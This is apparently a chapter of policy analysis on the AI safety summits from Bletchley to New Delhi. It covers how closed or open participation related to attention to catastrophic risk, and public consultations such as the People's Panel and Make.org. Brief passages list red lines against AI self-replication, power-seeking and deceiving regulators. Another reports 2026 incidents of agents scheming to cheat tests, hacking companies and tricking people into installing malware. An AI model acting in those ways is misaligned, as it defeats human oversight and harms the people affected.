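At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. These promises are much more definite than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. However, each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and no one can penalise a company that breaks its commitments. The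 companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including the public, would take part in assessing the risks.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of safety testing. Campaigners who want a pause in AI development organised the letter, so some of the pressure to keep a promise made at an invitation-only meeting came from people who would not have been invited.

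Governments agreed less widely at the AI Seoul Summit than the companies' promises might suggest. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended the summit but did not sign either document.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller still, with a few dozen scientists and policy experts at each meeting. Bengio convenes them with Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other prominent researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines for AI systems:

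- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase their own power and influence
- substantially helping someone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross one of the other lines

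It would be difficult to get 28 governments to agree to most of this list, since some of them hope to use AI to increase their own power. The scientists could agree on it partly because none of them had to enforce it. Colleagues known for warning about AI had also invited them, and researchers who consider the danger far-fetched would have had little reason to attend. Their agreement is good evidence that worried scientists in China and the West want similar limits. It is much weaker evidence of what AI scientists in general want, since the expert surveys show that they disagree about which risks matter most.

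The Singapore conference of April 2025 drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of competing American AI companies and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. The resulting Singapore Consensus set priorities for technical research on assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. The participants looked for work that rivals could share without giving up a competitive advantage, much as competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information. They left regulation aside, which probably made it easier to agree, because a company can support research on off-switches without accepting that a government may use one.

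### What closed doors make possible

One advantage of a closed meeting is that participants can look at unfinished or sensitive technical work. Researchers from the British government's AI taskforce opened the Bletchley roundtables with early findings, many of which had not been peer reviewed. Emran Mian, the senior official who testified with Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government could not publish everything it learned from testing capabilities related to national security. Results showing how well a model helps someone plan a biological attack are an obvious example.

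Much of the material did not need to be kept private. In one demonstration at Bletchley, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested they were working class. An MP asked for copies of the presentations, and Mian said he would have to check.

Closed meetings may also make it easier for rivals to speak frankly. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* noted that reporters could not enter the roundtables. The chairs' notes do not attribute remarks to anyone. Under those conditions, a minister whose country hosts large AI companies might raise the idea of a pause but avoid the subject on camera. This benefit is hard to verify, because the same secrecy hides what people said. Clifford declined to tell MPs about the content of negotiations or individual contributions. Martin's account suggests that people did at least disagree, though very politely.

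The clearest benefit of a small group is that it can reach a specific agreement. Nine companies and ten governments agreed on testing models before release, while the wider group agreed only on general aims. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could in theory abandon the agreement the next day.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul company commitments and Bengio's report to the summits' format, regular schedule and ability to secure concrete commitments. Bengio is one of the paper's 30 authors, and another, Yi Zeng, chaired a Bletchley roundtable, so this is partly the judgement of people who helped make the series work. The paper also judges the format as a whole, so it does not show that the same governments and companies would have refused to agree if more outsiders had attended.

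### The "missed opportunity" letter

On 30 October 2023, a day before the government published the guest list, more than 100 unions, civil society groups and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI. Connected by Data had coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions.

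The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote existential risks. They wrote that the companies that built the systems were helping to shape the rules, while the communities and workers most affected had been marginalised. Their examples of present harm included people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. They argued that addressing such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. One signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

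The guest list supports the complaint about workers better than the one about corporate dominance. It included no unions, but companies and industry groups made up only a third of it. At least two signatories of the letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were also on the list. On the second day, however, a few large companies had much more influence because the testing agreement depended on their consent.

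The organisers do not seem to have answered the letter directly, but Mian and Clifford responded to similar criticism from MPs. Mian called the split between groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with existential risk "massively oversold", and said that civil society organisations of both kinds had attended. Clifford pointed out that one roundtable had dealt with bias and other social harms. He denied that the big companies had captured the process, arguing that the summit's approach was to subject whoever built unusually powerful systems to unusual scrutiny. He also accepted that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and said that other officials were working on the rest.

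A two-day summit can't cover everything, and leaving some subjects to other bodies is reasonable, but only if those bodies do the work. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, noted that public bodies had issued just six reports in over a year under a voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms. When he asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, Mian had no answer. The people who lose most from this arrangement may be those with the least influence over what the other bodies do.

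### Did closure produce the focus on catastrophe?

These meetings might focus on catastrophe because invited experts would steer any closed meeting towards extreme risks, or because the organisers choose the subject first and then invite people who share their concern.

The UK government announced the objectives of the Bletchley summit in the same week that it began formal discussions with other countries and AI companies, so most guests had no chance to choose the focus. A smaller group could have influenced it earlier. By the summer of 2023, the government's AI taskforce had an advisory board that included Bengio, and three leading AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce access to their models. Publication dates can't show how much any of them shaped the agenda.

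But the organisers also invited people who disagreed with them. Twelve of the invited organisations and individuals issued a dissenting statement, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They wanted governments to prioritise regulating the full range of risks, starting by enforcing existing laws, and complained that the summit had admitted only a small part of civil society. One of the twelve, Marietje Schaake, had chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society. Martin also described a three-way disagreement between people who feared extinction, optimists such as the delegation from Meta, and a middle group that saw a series of separate, manageable problems.

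These critics joined the discussion at Bletchley but could not choose its question or negotiate the Declaration. They had little opportunity to change the text, because governments agreed it on the same day as the roundtables and had presumably settled most of the wording beforehand.

Other closed negotiations on AI have covered different subjects. In January 2023, governments preparing a Council of Europe treaty on AI moved the drafting into a group that excluded civil society observers. The treaty they produced deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, another negotiation among governments, included projects on disinformation and election integrity. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that British officials cited the existing G7 and OECD work as a reason to give Bletchley a narrower subject. Even a narrow focus on safety can leave out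 the most alarming possibilities. At the 1975 Asilomar meeting, invited biologists discussed laboratory accidents in genetic engineering and set biological weapons aside.

Closing a meeting probably makes the host's choice of subject harder to challenge, whatever the subject is, but it does not by itself make the meeting focus on catastrophe. The unions' letter arrived two days before the summit, when most of the preparation was complete, and the unions had no formal way to add an item to the programme.

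The 24 events that Britain held before the summit give a rough idea of what wider participation might have added. Hundreds of people from business, universities and civil society took part. In its summary, the UK government reported that they broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, but also raised disinformation, fraud, discrimination and job losses. This fits the finding that concern about one kind of AI risk need not displace concern about another. However, the participants were mostly professionals with an interest in AI, and officials wrote the summary without stating how many people held each view.

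An MP asked Clifford whether the next two summits, in South Korea and France, would also focus on safety. He said both hosts had accepted on that basis, but the decision would be theirs.

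## Did the AI summits turn away from catastrophic risk because they admitted more people?

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Both were much bigger than the Bletchley Park summit and gave catastrophic risk much less attention. Admitting more people may have caused the shift in attention, but the hosts' own priorities could explain both changes.

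### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi compared

The Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. Safety still had a small place in the programme, in one of five workstreams, which also covered trust and security, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The other four covered public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance.

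The Indian government built its programme around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. One group was called "Safe and Trusted AI". The others dealt with skills, inclusion, science, energy-efficient systems, access to computing power and data, and economic growth.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted how often each summit's main text refers to AI safety. The last column shows their figures from *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

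| Summit | People attending | Main subject | Who endorsed the text | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | about 100 to 150 | Dangers of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Paris, 2025 | over 1,000 | Investment, access and public benefit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 250,000 to 600,000 | Adoption and development | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

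The count of six for Paris is correct if it includes the word "safe", but word counts can make a text seem more concerned with safety than it is. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm. The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on safety, but they used the word "risk" only once in their statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. There they were referring to AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false information.

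The final text of the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, stated. It does not use "safe", "harm" or "catastrophic" either. In the closest passage, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories call for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and support voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

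India delayed publishing the summit statement to attract more signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. The final signatories include the United States, China and Russia.

### The expo

The India AI Impact Expo took place beside the summit at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It filled ten arenas and more than 70,000 square metres, according to Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026). There were 13 national or regional pavilions, including a shared African one. Digital India's *AI Moves from Labs to Life* gives more than 300 exhibitors, while Asianet Newsable's *India AI Summit 2026* gives more than 850. The higher figure may include start-ups that shared a stand.

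Visitors came mainly to see products. Deccan Herald reported that the exhibition interested students and the general public more than the sessions did, and that models built for Indian languages drew many of them. Protesters linked to the youth wing of the opposition Congress party made the most visible political statement on the exhibition floor, but their T-shirts attacked the prime minister and had nothing to do with AI. The organisers also collected more than 250,000 pledges for an "AI responsibility" campaign within 24 hours, a world record. A pledge commits the person who makes it, so it is a poor way to learn what that person wants from governments.

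Nobody seems to know how many people attended:

- On 18 February, Panda (2026), in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19*, reported nearly 250,000 visitors on the previous day alone.
- On the same date, Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026) gave nearly 250,000 as the total so far, most of them under 30, and more than 300,000 registrations.
- Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000 for the whole event.
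- On 20 February the responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than 500,000, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026).
- The government's later figure was about 600,000, in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public*.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting on different dates, and some may come from confusing registrations with visits. None of these sources explains whether a person who came on three days was counted once or three times. These differences hardly matter to the question of influence, since even 250,000 people would be more than 1,600 times the attendance at Bletchley.

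The government extended the expo's opening hours and added a public day on 21 February because of the crowds. It closed the expo to everyone except invited guests on 19 February, the day the national leaders met, according to News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21 following overwhelming response* (2026). So the New Delhi summit was a closed meeting of leaders with a very large open expo attached.

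### The theme came before the crowds

Visitors to the New Delhi expo cannot have caused the removal of "risk" and "safety" from the summit's declaration, because a late draft already lacked both words six days before the expo opened. EU officials sent this "revised" version to member states' delegates on 10 February, and it appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final text matches it almost word for word, apart from corrections to spelling and grammar and the removal of a blank space for the number of countries.

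The draft already used the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", although the matching working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI". Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) had listed the group under that name two days earlier, and the group kept it during the summit. Somebody in the negotiations probably preferred "secure" to "safe", but the published documents don't show who or why.

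Members of the public had an earlier chance to comment in June 2025, when the Indian government invited suggestions for the summit's themes and outcomes. In the invitation, the government had already announced that the summit would mark a shift "from action to measurable impact". MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) shows 645 submissions. Some respondents asked for more work on safety. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, proposed discussions on the safety and governance of AI agents, and one person suggested an advisory group on safe and secure AI. That person's suggestion appears three times, so the number of submissions is not the number of people who responded.

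Catastrophic risk lost its central place at the Paris summit, which was larger than Bletchley but still invitation-only. France had consulted citizens online beforehand, but the general public could not attend. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, cite former White House science official Alondra Nelson's observation that New Delhi was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation.

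The adoption agenda had already entered the series at Seoul in May 2024, while the meetings were still small. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that national leaders there called for "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats the addition of innovation as an early sign of the later change. Safety was still prominent at Seoul, where Singh and colleagues count 14 references to it.

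The government may have chosen a cheerful subject to suit the hundreds of thousands of young engineers it expected, so a draft from the week before the summit does not rule out the crowd's influence. However, the organisers explained their choices more by what India wanted from AI than by what visitors wanted to hear.

### Who set the programme in New Delhi?

The day before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, published an analysis of the summit's 793 public events, *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Gupta attributed about 40% of the events (roughly 320) to central and state government bodies and another 35% (roughly 280) to multinational companies and industry associations. That leaves about 200 for universities, civil society and everyone else.

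Gupta is a critic of the Indian government, and he does not explain in his article how he classified events with several organisers. But even if he overstated the government and industry shares by a third each, the two together would still have run half the programme. He also noted that company heads had their own roundtable, while trade unions and human rights groups had no event of equal standing.

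Visitors could choose which of these sessions to attend but had little say over what was offered. Physical access was also unreliable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* that on the first day, security staff cleared the exhibition around midday for a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi and kept the gates shut until about six in the evening.

Professional critics had little more access than the public. Nelson complained that the organisers had left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies were present. She said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

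### Closed bodies changed too

If wider attendance had caused the change, institutions that never admitted the public should have kept their old focus. Two such institutions are the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the time of Bletchley to test advanced models. Both are government bodies staffed by specialists.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US government turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Singh and colleagues describe as more favourable to innovation, with national security as a priority. So two institutions that were not open to the public dropped "safety" from their names within four months, well before the public attended the New Delhi expo.

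An institute can change its name without doing less work on catastrophic risk. Singh and colleagues write that renamed institutes now test AI systems for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and have moved away from earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech. Biological threats include catastrophic ones, such as an AI system helping someone create a pandemic. The British change may therefore have reduced work on near-term harms more than work on catastrophic risks. The American centre also still convenes an international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings.

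Both renamings are still evidence that public participation wasn't responsible, because they suggest that something was pushing governments away from the language of safety whether or not they admitted the public.

### What else could explain the change?

The hosts' aims are the most obvious alternative explanation. Macron wanted investment in French AI, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion around the time of the Paris summit. CSIS observes that the larger guest list made agreement harder but helped France attract investors. If this explanation is right, the desire for investment led to both the new theme and the larger summit, so neither had to cause the other.

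India's aims were similar. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*) that the summit had three goals: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. He said the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the summit brought investment announcements of more than $200 billion.

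American policy changed at almost the same time. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and replaced his predecessor's executive order on AI safety with one about removing barriers to American leadership. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

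This pressure cannot explain the whole change, because France was planning an "action" summit in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The explanation also only partly fits what happened in Paris. The United States refused to sign the summit statement, reportedly because the text supported multilateral governance and referred to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Safety is not among the reported objections. Britain also refused, partly because the statement did too little on national security. American policy probably had more effect on the New Delhi summit, where the United States signed a text full of voluntary measures.

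Industry gained from the new agenda, but its role in the change is harder to isolate because companies also had plenty of influence at Bletchley. The difference may lie in what the hosts asked of them. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul by the time of the Paris summit, but CSIS reports that none presented its framework in Paris. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead. Not all company leaders welcomed the change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

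Of the rival explanations, only the larger number of states is itself a form of openness. Speaking to Transformer, Lucia Velasco, who studies AI governance at Oxford, questioned why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far behind it in AI, and doubted that it made sense to discuss signs of rogue behaviour in an unreleased model with every government in the world. Poorer countries may also care more about getting access to AI than about distant dangers, and each additional signatory is another government that can object to a sentence.

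The Bletchley summit produced a strong warning about catastrophe even though 28 countries, including France and India, had to agree to it. Both governments already knew about catastrophic risk when they later hosted summits, but each chose a different focus. The number of states seems to explain why the New Delhi text was vague better than it explains the text's choice of subject.

The hosts' aims fit the timing best of these causes at both summits. American policy then made it easier to drop the language of safety, and the wish for many signatures made specific commitments less likely. Four summits are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. The evidence against the public as a cause is stronger, because it comes from dates and documents.

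### Near-term harms lost ground as well

Familiar harms did not replace catastrophic risk on the agenda in New Delhi. Gupta's rough keyword search found the programme full of words such as "innovation", "growth", "productivity" and "scale", while "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination", "accountability" and "human rights" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions. Alanoca and Okolo, writing for Brookings, judged that societal impact and solidarity had never been central to the summits and now seemed fully sidelined.

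The declarations support these accounts. At Bletchley, governments had at least endorsed fairness, privacy and human rights. The Paris signatories mentioned human rights, gender equality and consumer protection, and agreed to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "rights", "privacy", "bias" or "discrimination", though it does deal with retraining workers and with AI's growing demand for energy. The word "adoption" appears six times, five of them referring to wider use of AI.

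Company promises changed in the same direction. In New Delhi, 13 companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers tend to neglect. Both promises would produce useful information, especially for governments trying to predict job losses, but neither deals with whether a company should release a dangerous model, which the Seoul commitments did.

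Polls show that people worry a lot about near-term harms, so this result would be strange if visitors had been steering the summit. But those polls were mostly American, and a young Indian crowd may well have been keener on AI than the average American. The crowd's enthusiasm could have matched the host's agenda without causing it.

Talk about risk was easy to find at both the India and Paris summits, but little of it reached the official text. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* lists job disruption and the power consumption of data centres among the main topics in India. Yoshua Bengio also presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report there, and several civil society groups organised sessions on testing and evaluation. Paris had around 100 side events, some about losing control of AI, and CSIS describes the people at those events as having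 an almost separate summit.

### The case for the new agenda

The hosts and many participants from the Global South had good reasons to want a different subject. According to Singh and colleagues, India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. A government in that position may reasonably care more about whether its own schools and hospitals will be able to use AI than about how American companies test their next model.

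Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms, is a small example of adoption in practice. It needs only modest resources and fits legal systems that share India's common-law history, and organisations are now piloting it in African countries. The summit's Global AI Impact Commons is a public collection of such cases. It lists the money, technology and staff each one needed, so that other governments can copy what worked. Singh and colleagues suggest including failures too.

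Another argument for wider participation is that rules written by a few rich countries could protect the companies that already lead, and countries that only buy AI would have to accept the result. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, described opening the New Delhi summit to the public as a deliberate attempt to let more people hear leading AI thinkers. The Global Network Initiative, which organised side events on human rights and AI, welcomed the wider participation in *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026). The organisation helped bring nearly 50 academic and civil society leaders from the Global South to New Delhi, and more than 400 people attended its two events.

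Some supporters of AI safety agree with part of this criticism. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance group, told Transformer that the field had failed to bring the Global South into the conversation. Rachel Adams, founder of a research centre on AI governance in South Africa, made a similar complaint and was about to launch a network for safety research in the Global South. Both wanted more countries to take part in safety work, but the New Delhi declaration brought in more countries while including little on safety.

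Wider access also does not protect a country from an AI catastrophe that begins elsewhere. Nations without advanced models would suffer from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control like everyone else, and they are the least able to prevent either, so they have an interest in both agendas. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. That criticism applies to near-term harms as much as to catastrophic ones.

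### How catastrophic risk returned to politics

In February 2026, Abhishek Singh defended the change of subject by arguing that "the worst has not come true" over the previous two years. By that summer, people at the leading AI companies were publicly urging preparations for a slowdown.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories included OpenAI's chief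 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several founders of Anthropic. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, because no company or country could do so alone. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that sceptics of AI, academics and local opponents of data centres had led the campaign for a slowdown before senior people at the companies took it up. Outsiders had therefore kept the issue under discussion, but policymakers in Washington took it more seriously once insiders repeated it.

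Reports then emerged of AI agents misbehaving outside tests. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They cited agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. These lawmakers had already supported regulation, so their reaction does not show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. The August focus groups' reactions are better evidence of that.

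The subject reached international diplomacy again on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

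Real incidents and warnings from insiders seem to have driven this return. Public concern was high at the time, and no government had first closed a forum to the public, so wide public interest was evidently compatible with attention to catastrophe. But the compact is still only a proposal, and Britain has chosen to negotiate it in a fairly small group, the G20. With 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union as members, the G20 is smaller than the gathering at Bletchley and less than a quarter the size of the one in New Delhi.

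## What happened when the public was consulted alongside a summit?

Visitors to the New Delhi expo had no direct way to reach the people drafting the declaration. Three other projects tried to give the public that kind of access. Eleven people chosen by lottery met in London during the Bletchley summit, thousands of people voted online before the Paris summit, and campaigners have asked the United Nations to include citizens in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

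### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, the campaign that helped coordinate the "missed opportunity" letter, convened the People's Panel on AI in the week of the Bletchley summit. The organisers sent 4,123 invitations and recruited 11 members from across England. The members spent four days questioning experts, discussing their own experience and following news from the summit. They also attended the AI Fringe, a series of events meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. The Fringe was separate from the official summit, so it gave the panel no access to the negotiations.

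Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists the panel's seven recommendations:

- a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the Global South
- a British system of AI governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
- a campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes and workplaces
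- training for people whose work changes, perhaps with money from employers
- a continuing national conversation on AI, with a lasting role for the panel
- a shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs
- transparency at all times, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" that protects a company's secrets but that outsiders can examine when something goes wrong

The members presented this list on 3 November 2023. Governments had agreed the Bletchley Declaration two days earlier, and Britain had published its objectives for the summit eight weeks before that, so the panel could not have influenced either text. Meeting that week let the members react to the summit as it happened, but to affect it they would have had to finish before the drafting ended. An outside group that waited for the official objectives would have had eight weeks to recruit members, brief them and let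 them deliberate, and would then have needed a government willing to propose its wording.

The panel could have had an effect later. Representatives of Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and techUK, which represents technology companies, responded to the presentation. Six months later, Google and 15 other companies promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, the public would take part in assessing the risks of their models. That promise resembles what the panel wanted, and Google is a possible link. But unions and civil society groups had made similar demands before the panel met, so companies could easily have been asked to make the same promise without it. The warmest response Davies records came from techUK's deputy head, who called the panel "incredibly important", but praise is weak evidence of influence.

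On its last morning, the panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Members were glad the Declaration acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and liked the comparisons with safety systems in aviation and nuclear power. They wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists, the part citizens should play, and the current harms of AI, particularly through social media. They also wanted more on practical safety systems to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

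The citizens complained that the summit had said too little about present harms and too little about one catastrophic risk, weapons of mass destruction. They did not ask for one subject to replace the other. This is limited evidence, since a single worried member out of 11 could have put the weapons on the list. The members had also spent the week hearing about a summit devoted to extreme risks, which may have given them the idea. None of the seven recommendations they made after the review mentions weapons or loss of control, although a global governing body or a flight recorder could help with both.

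The influence of the convener, Connected by Data, is easier to see. In three of their seven recommendations, the members asked for a larger role for citizens, which Connected by Data campaigns for. The members may well have reached that view themselves after a week of being taken seriously. With a different convener, such as a laboratory that tests dangerous models, they might have said more about testing.

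### Eleven thousand people online

The consultation before the Paris summit was far larger and had official backing. Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations, held it with several research and policy organisations, in partnership with the French Presidency. From September to 4 November 2024, the organisers asked participants for ideas on how AI could serve the public good.

The consultation's final report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), reports 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. Make.org's results page lists 649 proposals instead of 575 and doesn't explain the difference. Moderators accepted 502 proposals. On average, each participant cast about ten votes and each accepted proposal received about 240.

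The organisers sorted proposals by how people voted and grouped similar ones into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. The popular idea with the most proposals (34) was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. They included keeping AI under human control to prevent abuses and a potential loss of control. One participant wanted to "control AI before it controls us". According to the results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 86% of votes on this idea were in favour, slightly more than for global governance of AI (85%) or protecting democracies (84%).

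That 86% should be read with caution because the organisers built the popular ideas from proposals that more than 63% of voters supported, so every popular idea was bound to score well. The idea also covered several wishes. Someone who wanted teachers to remain human and someone who feared a runaway machine would both have found a proposal to support within it.

A complete ban on AI was one of the controversial ideas, with 14 proposals. Make.org shows the votes on two of them. In one, a participant wrote that people were already putting AI to perverse uses, and 49% of voters agreed while 39% disagreed. In the other, a participant called AI a nuisance that destroys jobs and creates misery, and 44% agreed while 38% disagreed. If each proposal received about 240 votes, chance could explain either lead. Both participants wanted to ban AI because of harm it was already doing, so a person can call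 for a complete ban without ever having thought about extinction.

The largest group of proposals in the consultation, 56 in all, concerned using AI to simplify administrative procedures, and voters were divided on the idea. This focus is roughly what one would expect from the question, since people asked for ideas to serve the public good will think of improvements to everyday services, such as shorter queues at the tax office, before they think of limits on the most powerful models.

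Participants chose whether to take part. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 35 to 44 cast 8% but make up 15%. The organisers took their population figures from France's statistics office, so most voters were presumably French, though later accounts call the consultation global. Correcting for age would have been simple, but the participants would still have been self-selected.

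### From proposals to priorities

Hundreds of proposals have to be condensed into a short list to be useful to a summit. Some of the proposals most relevant to catastrophic risk became hard to find when the organisers gave each group of proposals a title.

| Title of the popular idea | A proposal grouped under it |
|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society | Keep AI under human control to prevent a potential loss of control |
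| Expand funding for research on AI biases | Create an international virtual lab to test AI security and prevent misuse |
| Limit the environmental impact of AI | Halt the development of AI if it becomes too harmful |

An official who read only the titles of the consultation's main themes would have concluded that the public cared about bias and energy use and had said nothing about security testing or stopping development. The grouping had some justification, since the proposal to halt development does seem to have been about environmental damage. But anyone who measures public concern by theme titles, as a busy negotiator would, will undercount concern about catastrophe.

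The next step added expert opinion. The Future Society ran a parallel consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The partners then presented combined results on 9 December 2024 to more than 100 leaders from government, industry and civil society at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists five priorities:

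1. global governance that involves civil society and the Global South, with an international scientific panel on AI risks
2. shared standards for safe AI, with clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on whether companies keep their commitments
3. education about AI for everyone, and a task force on disruption to the labour market
4. environmental sustainability, with a leaderboard that compares models
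5. AI that addresses existing public needs, such as healthcare and climate action

Risk was more prominent in this list than in the titles of the citizens' ideas, probably mostly because of the experts. None of the 15 popular ideas mentions thresholds or a report card, and The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes the expert input as crucial for turning broad wishes into concrete recommendations. Combining the two groups made the experts' proposals look as if more than 10,000 citizens had asked for them. It also makes the consultation a poor test of whether the public would have kept catastrophic risk on the agenda without the experts.

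The combination did have a practical advantage, because a threshold gives negotiators something definite to accept or refuse. It sets in advance how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. "Keep AI under human control" is difficult to put into a declaration, because every government can agree to it and carry on as before.

### What the Paris summit delivered

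Two months later, the summit produced outcomes close to several of the requests. The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, reviewed the results. In *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) judged that the summit had partly filled the gaps in AI governance, but warned that major risks would probably go unchecked without enforceable rules.

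| What the consultations asked for | What came out of Paris |
|---|---|
| A leaderboard on the sustainability of AI models | The AI Energy Score Leaderboard |
| A task force on labour market disruption | A network of observatories on AI and work |
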